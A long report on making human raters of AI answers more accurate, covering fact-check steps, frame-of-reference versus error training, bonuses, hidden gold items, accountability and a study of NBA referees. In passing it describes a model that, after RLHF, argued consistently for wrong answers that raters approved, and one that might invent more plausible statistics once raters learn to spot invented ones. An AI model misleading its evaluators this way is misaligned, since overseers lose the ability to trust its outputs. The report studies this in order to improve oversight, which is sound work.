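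The first step matters most because it is the only one that can help a rater who shares the user's mistake. The evidence for it is indirect. In the anchoring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, an irrelevant number did not sway students who thought they knew the answer, and looking up a claim gives a rater similar knowledge. But asking people to look things up is not enough. Hosking and colleagues asked their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the raters still missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. The pasted link is meant to make the search harder to skip, though a rater could still paste a link without reading the page, or find a page that repeats the mistake.

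The experiments on general knowledge and car prices support the second step. In the general-knowledge experiment, though, the benefit was that participants better judged how confident to be, which helps a programme only if raters can mark a label as uncertain or pass it to an expert. The third step adapts the question that worked on the death-penalty students. The results of Duan and colleagues count against both steps, because their workers did much the same things without becoming clearly more accurate. Those workers had nothing to consult when they began to doubt, so the check puts the search first to give raters something to consult.

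Each step takes time. If a comparison takes five minutes and the check adds two, a rater produces about 343 labels in a 40-hour week instead of 480. With fewer labels, the random error in their average grows by about 18%. Buying more labels can offset that error, but not a bias the raters share. The check is worth the extra time if it reduces that bias, but not if raters fill in the boxes after making up their minds.

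The check also suits only some items. A poem or advice on a gift may contain no factual claim to look up, and raters who must find one will invent one. The guide should tell them to skip the first and third steps for such items.

A programme could test the check at the start of a data contract. According to Lambert, the first weeks serve partly for calibration, and teams expect to throw out more of the early labels than the later ones. An experiment would therefore put less usable data at risk then than later. The programme could randomly assign raters to get the old warning, the full check or only its first step, looking up the claim, and give everyone the same gold items. If the first step alone does as well as all three, the programme can drop the other two to save time.

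## Training raters

Unlike instructions, training can show raters where they went wrong, because they practise on examples and then find out what marks they should have given. In experiments on job-performance ratings, people who learned what good and bad work looks like usually became more accurate, while people who learned about common rating errors mostly changed the pattern of their marks. General courses on bias have had a small average effect. None of these experiments trained people to rate AI answers, though a few involved people who score essays for state tests.

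### Two courses for the same task

Employers use managers' ratings of their staff to decide pay and promotion, so psychologists have spent decades trying to improve those ratings. Error training teaches raters to recognise and avoid faults such as halo and leniency. Standards training, which psychologists call frame-of-reference training, uses examples and feedback to teach raters what each level of quality looks like.

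Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 students to error training, standards training, a mixture of both, or no training. The students then watched six videos, each of a manager talking with the same difficult subordinate, and rated every manager from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as how well he resolved conflict. Borman had made the videos for his own research, so Pulakos could use the average ratings from Borman's 14 experts as true scores.

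Each course lasted about an hour and a half and used the same two practice videos. In the error course, the trainer introduced the first manager as a very good interviewer. His true scores ranged from 3.3 to 6.1, so trainees who gave him high marks for everything had let the introduction influence them. The trainer used their marks to explain halo, then covered other errors, such as marking everyone near the middle of the scale, comparing a manager with the previous one, and being too generous.

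In the standards course, the trainer described what a manager would do to earn a high, average or low mark on each of the five scales. Trainees marked the two practice videos, discussed which of the manager's actions justified each mark, and learned how accurate their marks were.

| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Average mark compared with true average |
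|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.27 too high |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.38 too high |
| Standards training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.01 too low |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.03 too low |

The distances are in points on the seven-point scale. The correlation measures how closely a rater's marks rose and fell with the true scores across managers. Pulakos averaged the correlations on a transformed scale, on which the four groups' averages were 0.82, 1.01, 1.22 and 1.01. The table shows these averages converted back to correlations.

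Standards training brought marks 31% closer to the true scores. Error training brought them 8% closer, which could be due to chance. But on the correlation, people with error training did significantly better than people with no training. Pulakos's conclusion that error training had no effect on accuracy is therefore true of only one of the two measures.

A rater who compares two answers only has to put them in the right order, so the correlation is the better measure for that job. A rater who approves answers above a certain mark, or an overseer who judges one output at a time, also needs to get the level of the score right. Error training may therefore help more with comparisons than with single scores.

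The evidence on this point is mixed. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes an experiment by Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) in which university supervisors' ratings correlated less with the true scores after error training.

### Why fixing the pattern did not fix the marks

Error training reduced halo, the error it was designed to reduce. Untrained raters gave each manager marks that were too similar across the five qualities. After error training, the marks for different qualities were about as closely related, on average, as the true scores were. By this measure, the training had almost eliminated halo, but the marks were hardly any more accurate. Raters can make their marks less similar by changing any of them, and the training did not teach them which ones were wrong.

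The results for leniency are even less favourable to error training. The trainer had warned against marking too generously, but raters who took the error course still did so, if anything slightly more than untrained raters. Raters who took only the standards course, which taught them what performance at each mark looked like, gave almost exactly the right marks on average, although their trainer had never mentioned leniency.

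Adding error training to standards training made the correlation significantly worse. Several students who took both courses told Pulakos that they had spread out their marks to "avoid the errors", even though they would have preferred to mark some managers more evenly. A warning about flattery could cause similar overcorrection.

The students' reports are anecdotal, and Pulakos offers another explanation. The mixed course covered two sets of material in the same hour and a half, so trainees may have had too much to learn. In pilot sessions, people could not absorb standards for seven qualities in that time, so the experiment used five. Its design cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, a programme with limited training time should not use it to teach a list of rating errors.

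Bernardin and Pence had found a more harmful effect in *Effects of rater training* (1980). They divided 72 students into three groups and asked them to rate two instructors on 13 aspects of their work. One group received error training, another received an early form of standards training, and the third received no training. According to Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, the error-trained students showed less leniency and halo than the others, but their ratings were significantly less accurate than either other group's. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught students a new habit of giving lower and more varied marks, whether or not the instructors deserved them.

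Both results are consistent with *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, which found almost no relationship between error measures and accuracy. Pulakos's error course would have seemed successful if judged only by halo.

### How much standards training helps

Pulakos found that standards training brought ratings closer to the true scores, with an unusually large effect of almost two standard deviations. Reviews that combine many experiments estimate a smaller effect.

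*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled 29 studies, most of them on job performance. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. The average effect of standards training on accuracy was 0.83 standard deviations in the first review and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019).

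If accuracy is normally distributed, an effect of 0.83 makes the average trained rater more accurate than 80% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.50 makes that rater more accurate than 69%. Even the smaller effect is large for a course that often takes an afternoon or less. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the difference between the reviews, including sample size and the measures of accuracy. The later estimate is safer to plan with because it draws on more experiments.

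Roch and colleagues also found that standards training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. The correlation that Borman devised and Pulakos used was among the most improved. Stamoulis notes the criticism that this measure ignores how far marks are from the true scores. A rater who gave every manager two points too many would still have a perfect correlation.

The effect of error training on accuracy is harder to sum up in one number because it depends on what the course emphasises. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite the 1994 review for this point. Some courses give raters a pattern to imitate by teaching them what a normal set of marks should look like. Courses that have raters discuss why a particular mark was wrong are closer to standards training.

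The 1994 review also found a large effect (0.77) for observation training, which teaches raters to notice and remember what they see, for example by taking notes, but few experiments have tested it. It probably matters less for AI answers, because raters can reread the text instead of relying on memory, as they must when rating an employee's year of work. It could still help people who judge long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps.

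### Practice, feedback and clear examples

Standards training combines a lesson, practice and feedback, so the averages don't show which part makes raters more accurate. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested these parts separately against a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The lesson made raters agree with one another more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

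This result helps explain the earlier ones. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence ran their standards course as a 45-minute lecture and discussion, with no practice or feedback. According to Stamoulis, it left students no more accurate than those with no training. In Pulakos's experiment, people in both courses practised on the same videos, so practice alone can't explain why the standards group did better. But the trainer told that group how accurate their marks were, while the error group learned only which errors their marks seemed to show. This feedback may explain much of the advantage that Pulakos credited to the standards.

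The lesson may still be necessary. Athey and McIntyre (1987), whose experiment Stamoulis also describes, credited the standards and examples for the gain in accuracy. They compared raters who received standards training with a group that received only information about the job. But the standards course also included practice and feedback, and it lasted longer than the error course, so the comparison can't show whether the standards and examples caused the gain. Raters probably learn more from being told the correct mark if they also know what that mark means.

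Higher agreement without higher accuracy is a warning sign for a rating programme, because raters who take the same training may all learn its mistakes.

The clarity of the examples also seems to matter. Pulakos's standards course improved accuracy on only three of the five qualities. One of these was how well a manager helped the subordinate develop, for which the top mark required specific actions such as setting dates to review progress. The course did not clearly help with rapport, for which the top mark required a "warm and supportive" discussion. Pulakos suggests that the clearer descriptions were easier to teach, but she proposed this only after seeing the results. If she is right, it should be easier to train raters to judge factual accuracy than tone.

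Training also has to match the form that raters fill in. In a later experiment, *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) randomly assigned 144 students to one of two rating forms and one of three courses. One form asked how good each manager was, and the other asked how many times he did certain things. One course taught standards of quality, another taught students to memorise the important actions and count them, and the third was an unrelated role-play exercise.

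Students who had to judge quality were most accurate after the standards course, though the counting course also helped. Only the counting course helped students who had to count. Raters who will give an overall preference should therefore practise choosing between whole answers, while those who will count the unsupported claims in an answer should practise finding and counting such claims.

### People who rate for a living

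Most of these experiments used students with little experience of the task. Professional raters may gain less from training because they have already learned the standards or have firm ones of their own.

The closest parallel to rating AI outputs is marking school essays, where people use a guide to score many pieces of writing on several qualities. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced markers in the US state of Georgia to two versions of standards training. In one, markers worked through the material alone and discussed their progress with a trainer at set points. In the other, groups of about 11 worked with a trainer and discussed the sample essays together. All the markers then scored the same 50 essays, and a panel of experts had agreed on the correct score for each.

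Raczynski had expected the discussions to help, but the training worked equally well without them, and training alone took less time and money. This is useful for companies whose contractors work from home. But every marker received some standards training, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy the training added.

Earlier studies of essay marking, which Raczynski reviews, were small or did not assign markers at random. In a 1998 study by Weigle, 16 markers scored essays before and after standards training. They became more consistent with themselves, but some remained stricter than others. In a 2010 study by Wolfe and McVay, markers who trained online were more accurate than those who trained in a classroom, but the researchers had not randomly assigned markers to the two groups.

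Results for doctors and other health professionals are less encouraging. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of examiners who mark students in practical medical exams. Most attempts to align examiners' judgements used standards training, often with videos and group discussion. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or consistency, while others found little change or stricter marking. The stricter examiners may have been correcting earlier generosity, like that of Pulakos's untrained students, or may just have become more suspicious.

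In one of the studies, 18 examiners marked videos of a neurological examination. Some then received no training, some a half-hour session, and some that session plus two hours of practice and discussion. When they marked the same videos two months later, the training had not significantly improved agreement among them. With so few examiners, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. In a larger randomised trial, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar had 47 surgeons assess trainees' stitching and knot-tying, some of them after standards training, and found no significant effect.

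Thampy and colleagues also found that the benefits seemed clearest for borderline performances. That makes sense, because experienced examiners don't need training to recognise an excellent or hopeless student. The equivalent among AI answers would be a fluent answer with one serious mistake, or two good answers when only one is fully correct. A course for experienced raters should focus on these cases.

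It is safer to offer standards training to every rater, and use gold items to find out who improves, than to try to save money by training only those whose judgement looks unusual. Bernardin and Buckley, who set out the case for standards training in 1981, thought that unusual raters would gain the most. Stamoulis tested this idea and found that the training improved accuracy, but did not find that unusual raters improved more than others. Thampy and colleagues cite research on hospital examiners which suggests that experienced ones may resist a standard that conflicts with their own.

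### Training against bias in general

Standards training prepares people for one kind of judgement. A general course on bias would be more useful if people could apply it to any task and to mistakes that nobody thought to include in the rating guide.

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues tested single training sessions in two experiments. Participants either played a computer game or watched an educational video. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The second covered anchoring and two other biases. Players of the game made decisions likely to bring out each bias, then received personal feedback and more practice. The video explained the biases and how to reduce them.

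The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% in a follow-up test two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. Practice with feedback again did better than explanation alone, though the gap had narrowed by the follow-up. It is encouraging that the effect lasted, but people at the follow-up knew they were taking part in research on the same training, which may have reminded them to apply it.

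Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided such reminders in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave the training to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also solved a business case as part of their ordinary coursework. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overlooked evidence of danger. Course timetables determined whether students took the training before or after the case, and nobody told them the two were connected.

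Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first impression of the case. One version of the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 19% and another as 29%. Either would be a useful gain from one session. However, the timetables did not assign students truly at random, so the trained and untrained students may have differed in other ways.

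The case is some of the best evidence that people can apply training on bias to a problem that doesn't look like the exercises. But it is still very different from rating AI answers. The students had data that contradicted their first impression and only had to look for it. A rater drawn to a confident answer may have no such data on the screen and would have to find it elsewhere.

These two papers also come from overlapping groups of researchers who developed the training themselves. Swaryandini and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly, pooling 54 trials of training against cognitive bias. They found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people. This is around half the later estimate for standards training, but it mostly measures how well people resist a bias, while the standards training estimate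 measures how accurately they mark.

Knowing more about bias doesn't guarantee better ratings. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave 85 psychology students one of four courses or no training, then had them rate an office worker in a video. Students whose course covered rating errors knew more about bias afterwards. But the ratings of the worker's main tasks closest to the experts' came from students whose course combined error training with standards, observation and knowledge of the job.

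This combined course did well, unlike the mixture in Pulakos's experiment, so error training is not always a hindrance. The researchers did not assign the students at random, and each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study can't show what the part on errors contributed. It does suggest that a course that teaches the standards can also mention errors, if raters have time to learn both.

### Learning to judge AI text

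Research on training people to judge text from language models has mostly tested whether they can tell it from human writing. Raters of AI answers don't need this skill, because they already know the source. But the research is still evidence about whether people can learn to notice things in fluent text that they would otherwise miss.

An early attempt to train raters had little success. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. Untrained raters did no better than chance at distinguishing human text from text by GPT-3, then a leading model. The researchers tried three quick kinds of training: detailed instructions, examples with comments, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best raised accuracy to 55%, and the gain was not significant across all three kinds of text.

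Later studies had better results, even though the models had improved. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), Milička and colleagues gave about 250 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Half of the participants found out after each pair whether they had been right, and the others found out only at the end. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate.

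They also became better at knowing when they might be wrong. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, partly because they had false ideas about what AI text looks like. Feedback largely corrected this. For a rating programme, the second benefit may be as valuable as the first, since a rater who knows they might be wrong can look up a fact or pass the item to an expert.

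Experience may work the same way as feedback. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had annotators judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. A majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, though none of the five had received special training. This shows that the articles contained signs a reader could notice. But the researchers did not assign people to use ChatGPT, so the study can't show that using it gave them this skill.

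Kamali and colleagues reported in 2026 that intelligence analysts also got better at spotting AI-generated images after a half-hour lesson. But the people in all of these studies learned to tell where something came from, not whether it was true. A correct answer can have every sign of AI writing, so a rater who learned only those signs would have learned nothing about which of two AI answers is better.

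Practice on the raters' real task is more relevant, but a brief warm-up is not enough. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study practised on ten items and still approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

### A standards session for one kind of mistake

To try standards training, a programme could begin with a single quality, such as factual accuracy, and write examples for several levels of it. The table gives such examples for the case of the user who believes antibiotics shorten a cold and wants help persuading a doctor.

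| Accuracy mark | Friendly example | Blunt example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises the user's plan and agrees that antibiotics will help | Agrees in one sentence and lists phrases to use |
| 4 | Kindly says that most colds clear up without antibiotics, but leaves open whether they would shorten one | Says the same in one sentence |
| 7 | Sympathises, then explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't act on them | States the same facts without sympathy |

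Each mark has a friendly and a blunt example so that raters can't infer the mark from tone. The set should also include examples in which the user is right.

After going through the examples, raters would mark new answers one at a time and see the correct mark and the reason for it after each one. The reason should point to something in the text or in a reliable source, such as a health service's page on colds, because a rater who learns only that the answer deserved a 1 may wrongly conclude that its friendly tone lowered the mark. If raters will compare answers in their normal work, the practice should use pairs.

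The hour and a half of training would take each rater as long as 18 comparisons at five minutes each, or just under 4% of one week's work. The three-step check described earlier would take as long as about 137 comparisons every week. Preparing the training examples would take the most work, because experts have to write them and agree on the marks. A programme that already has gold items could use some of them for practice, as long as it keeps others for testing.

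The course can also improve the guide. If experts can't agree on the mark for an example, the standard is probably unclear, and training raters to apply it would only teach them one expert's opinion. Raters' questions during practice would reveal other gaps in the guide.

### Forgetting, new subjects and new models

Few of these experiments show how long better ratings last. Pulakos tested people straight after the course. Stamoulis describes a three-day workshop for managers by Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975) whose effects lasted for six months, but the researchers measured rating errors, not accuracy. Since Pulakos based her error course on that workshop, the managers may well have kept a habit that did not make their ratings more accurate.

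Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested their students again after a month. Students recalled events from a short film better each time they took the test, whichever course they had taken. In a programme that retested only its trained raters, this improvement would have looked like a lasting benefit of the course.

Regular feedback would probably prevent forgetting better than an annual refresher. A programme could mix a few gold items into each week's work and show raters the correct answers at the end of the week. This continues the part of standards training that has the best evidence, and doesn't require raters to remember a lecture. Raters may recognise gold items whose answers they have seen, so the programme would need to keep adding new ones.

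A larger problem is whether training carries over to new subjects. The managers whom Pulakos's students rated in the test were doing the same job as those in the practice videos, and talking to the same subordinate, so her results show only that people can learn to rate one task well. A rater who has learned to recognise a good answer about colds has not learned to recognise a good answer about tax or a well-written program. Some habits, such as checking the user's claim before judging the tone, may carry over, but the knowledge of what is correct will not. A company whose raters cover many subjects would need examples for each subject, or raters who specialise.

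AI models also change, unlike the employees in a training video. Raters trained on the early mistakes of Wen and colleagues' reading model could have learned to look for self-contradictory arguments. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent, so raters who relied on contradictions to spot errors would have been more likely to approve them.

The raters' own labels can speed up this change. If a course teaches raters to reject answers with invented statistics, the reward model will learn to give such answers low scores, and the main model will produce fewer statistics that raters recognise as invented. It may stop inventing them, or it may invent more plausible ones. Raters need to check figures against their sources to tell which has happened, because a plausible invention won't match what they have learned a suspicious figure looks like. Training should therefore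 teach raters how to find out whether an answer is right, and use a model's typical mistakes only as practice material.

A programme can test which of these its raters have learned by giving them gold items from both the old model and the new one. Suppose untrained raters approve 50% of the wrong answers from each model, while trained raters approve 30% of the old model's and 45% of the new model's. The course cut the false positive rate by 20 percentage points for the model it was based on, but by only five for the model the raters now judge. In that case, the programme should replace the practice examples with recent mistakes before it trains anyone else, and repeat the test with each major release.

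## Paying raters and holding them to account

Trained raters may skip checking an answer even when they know how, because checking takes time and nobody may notice if they don't do it. Pay and accountability can give them a reason to check. In experiments, however, students offered even a month's income as a bonus worked longer but were not much more accurate, and a badly designed bonus can reward a bias. Having to explain a judgement helps only under certain conditions. The best evidence from real work comes from basketball referees, whose measured racial bias disappeared after it was widely publicized. It is unclear whether they changed because they knew about the bias or because so many people were watching.

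### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

A rater might approve an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold after reading only its first sentence. A bonus for accuracy could slow that rater down. It would probably help less with a rater who reads every word but believes antibiotics work, because that rater is already trying. The raters who earned bonuses from Wen and colleagues worked hard and still approved many wrong answers.

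In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi standard tests of bias to find out how much effort helps. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions about a different bias with a chance to win either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. Each session was randomly assigned one of the two amounts. The larger was slightly more than the typical student's monthly income.

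The trick puzzles each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. The probability questions asked how likely someone is to have a disease after a positive test, which people overestimate when they forget how rare the disease is. The logic questions asked which cards to turn over to test a rule.

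| Task | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick puzzles | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, abstract wording | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, everyday wording | 25% | 33% |
| Logic, abstract wording | 19% | 14% |
| Logic, everyday wording | 59% | 62% |

Students spent 39% longer on each question when $130 was at stake, but their performance improved by a statistically significant amount only on the trick puzzles. The larger bonus did not reduce anchoring. Estimates rose by about five points under both bonuses when the irrelevant number was ten points higher.

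The results are consistent with moderate gains on the everyday questions, of up to 18 points for probability and 14 for logic. On the abstract versions, the experiment ruled out gains of more than about four points. A panel of 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students had expected more, predicting on average that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

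Enke and colleagues suggest that people needed "the right way of looking at the problem" more than extra effort. Checking the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle reveals the mistake, because the total comes to 120 shillings instead of 110. But someone who has forgotten how rare a disease is may not notice the mistake even after thinking for another three minutes.

Unlike these students, raters can look things up, so pay may help them more on factual questions than it helped the students. It is less likely to improve judgements of tone. A small bonus may not even make raters try harder. Students spent about as long on questions worth $1.30 as on unpaid ones, but the unpaid questions always came first, so practice could have made students faster on the paid questions and hidden a small increase in effort.

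### Checking an AI's figures for a bonus

Beck and colleagues tested a bonus on work much closer to rating. They asked 2,784 Americans on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control which were wrong, and experts had established the correct figures.

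The experiment varied three features of the task independently, which produced eight groups:

- Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.
- Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong.
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. Neither the bonus nor the opening suggestions meaningfully affected accuracy.

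This was a weak test of pay. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4% of the basic fee, and people who doubted they could beat 90% of the others had little reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already doing their best. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count, even though those rules appeared on every screen. Earlier studies of crowd workers, which they review, have found mixed results for performance bonuses, and higher fixed pay has not consistently improved labels.

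Requiring a correction had a clearer effect. People who had to supply the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they accepted more of the wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The paper's abstract presents the increase in accepted errors as a loss of engagement, but the extra work seems to have made people need more doubt before they objected, rather than making them worse at spotting errors.

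A programme should therefore avoid requiring extra work for only one verdict. If raters must write a reason for rejecting an answer but not for approving one, some will approve answers they doubt. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

Paying per comparison creates a similar problem. Suppose a programme pays $1.50 for a comparison that takes five minutes, or $18 an hour. A rater who spends two more minutes looking up the main claim earns only $12.86 an hour. The programme would need to pay for the extra time before it could expect a bonus to encourage checking.

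A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance in the study, but that is not enough reason for a programme to hire sceptics or use warnings to create them. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Sceptics also had an advantage in this test because more than half of the suggestions were wrong.

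### Why paying for agreement backfires

Paying raters for accuracy requires knowing which labels are accurate. Paying them for agreeing with the majority doesn't require correct answers, and it works fairly well when most raters are right. But when most raters share a bias, it penalises those who judge correctly.

Suppose 100 of a rater's comparisons each week are between a flattering wrong answer and a plain right one, and 70% of raters, judging independently, choose the flattering answer. The programme pays 10 cents for each label that matches the majority of the other raters who judged the same pair. The majority favours the flattering answer 78% of the time if three others judged the pair, and 90% of the time if nine did.

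The table compares this scheme with payment on gold items. In the gold scheme, ten of the 100 pairs have known answers, and the programme pays $1 for each of those the rater gets right. Both schemes pay at most $10.

| Rater | Paid to match three others | Paid to match nine others | Paid on ten gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the flattering answer | $7.84 | $9.01 | $0 |
| Always chooses the right answer | $2.16 | $0.99 | $10 |

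The rater who resists flattery loses $5.68 a week when three others judge each pair and $8.02 when nine do. Collecting more labels per item is the usual way to reduce random error, but here it increases the penalty for being right.

Under this incentive, a rater who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds can still earn more by choosing the friendly answer if they expect most colleagues to choose it. Agreement would then rise, and a manager who used it to measure quality would think the ratings had improved. A warning about flattery would have to overcome the pay scheme, because a rater who followed it would lose money unless more than half of the others also chose the right answer.

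### Paying on hidden gold items

Gold items avoid this problem as long as raters can't recognise them. A rater who doesn't know which ten of the 100 pairs determine the bonus has to judge all of them carefully. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models such a scheme mathematically for preference labels. In the model, a company cannot see how much effort a rater makes, so it pays a bonus to raters whose answers to *n* gold items pass a test.

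If effort were fixed, adding gold items would quickly remove almost all doubt about who deserved the bonus. But raters respond to the test. As it becomes more precise, a rater who is comfortably above the pass mark can ease off and still expect to pass, so raters end up close to the mark, where the result is hardest to predict. The company's loss from being unable to see effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to

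$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

By this rule, increasing the number of gold items from 25 to 100 would only reduce the loss to about 42% of its original size. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

They also conclude that a gold item should look like ordinary work and have a nearly certain answer, since otherwise a careful rater with different tastes may fail. They tested the first point with 90 people on Prolific, comparing realistic gold items with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". People who got every realistic item right did better on the rest of the work than those who missed one, and this gap was wider than for the obvious checks. The result shows that realistic items are better at identifying good raters, but not that basing pay on them makes anyone more accurate.

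Their method of finding gold items could reintroduce raters' bias towards agreeable answers. It selects the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and treats the model's preference as correct. On most of the datasets they examined, these preferences matched more than 90% of human labels. But if raters and the reward model both favour agreeable answers, they will also match when the agreeable answer is wrong. Shapira and colleagues found this bias in public reward models. Because reward models are trained on earlier raters' labels, paying raters to match such a model would in effect pay them to agree with those earlier raters.

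Liu and colleagues suggest human experts could screen the selected items. For factual questions, the experts should check each answer against a reliable source rather than say which answer they prefer. They would also need to add harder items, because a rater who gets the obvious ones right may still miss a well-argued mistake. Some of the friendly answers must be correct, or raters could earn the whole bonus by rejecting every friendly answer.

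### Answering to someone

A programme can also make raters answerable to a person. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability helps most when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it to someone whose views they don't know.

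These conditions matter because people who know what their audience thinks can simply adopt its view, and people who have already committed to an answer tend to spend their effort defending it. People who don't know their audience's view have to prepare for objections from any side, which makes them look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. One researcher in this field told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that people also need to respect the audience they answer to.

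In experiments, people generally do better when they have to explain their process than when they are judged by the outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which people who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly and judged more accurately how confident to be. But participants in most of these experiments did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good. Employees usually do know, and may follow an approved procedure even when it is a bad one. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in other ways. People who had to explain their process often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those judged by outcomes were offered only money.

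*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, supports the concern about pleasing an audience. It found that accountability could lead staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A manager who warns raters about flattery and then asks them to justify their labels has revealed which answers the manager is likely to distrust, so the safest response for a rater is to mark down anything friendly. The reviewer should therefore ask how the rater checked an answer, without hinting at the expected verdict. A programme could tell raters at the start of the week that a medical editor will pick two of their labels and ask what they looked up. Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording can turn such a request from a friendly enquiry into an accusation.

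A rating programme can hold raters accountable for both their process and their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 study of forecasters, found that those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for their process. They also shared knowledge more effectively than those accountable only for results. Unlike forecasts, most preference labels are never shown to be right or wrong, so a rating programme would need gold items with known answers to measure raters' results.

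Making raters answer to each other is riskier. *PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which two crowd workers label political posts side by side, see each other's answers as they work and, in some versions, learn each other's political leanings. The paper outlines a controlled experiment to test whether this reduces bias but reports no results. Raters who see a partner's answer know what their audience thinks, and may copy it.

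### The referees who stopped favouring their own race

In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) studied referees in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, who made the same kind of judgement for years. An earlier study by Price and Wolfers had found that NBA referees called more fouls on players of another race. That finding reached the front page of the *New York Times* in May 2007, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it.

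In a 2014 working paper, Pope and colleagues compared seasons before and after the publicity. They measured how many more fouls a player received per 48 minutes, the length of a game, when none of the referees shared his race than when all of them did.

| Seasons beginning in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
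| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The bias was small, about 4% of all fouls in the original study, but it had persisted for more than a decade among professionals with strong incentives to make correct calls. Its disappearance is the strongest field evidence that awareness can reduce a bias. The result is less certain than the paper's title implies, because the fall from 0.23 to zero has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way and is significant only at the 10% level. A separate test of yearly figures found a significant shift in 2007. But there was no comparison group of referees who had not been exposed to the publicity, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

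The study also measured fairness between races, not whether each call was correct, so referees could have removed the racial difference by making different mistakes.

Pope and colleagues looked for signs that the league had intervened. Officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed referees' training or incentives. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and newcomers were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of games with racially mixed referee crews did not rise after 2007. In 2014 the researchers therefore thought that individual referees had most likely changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias.

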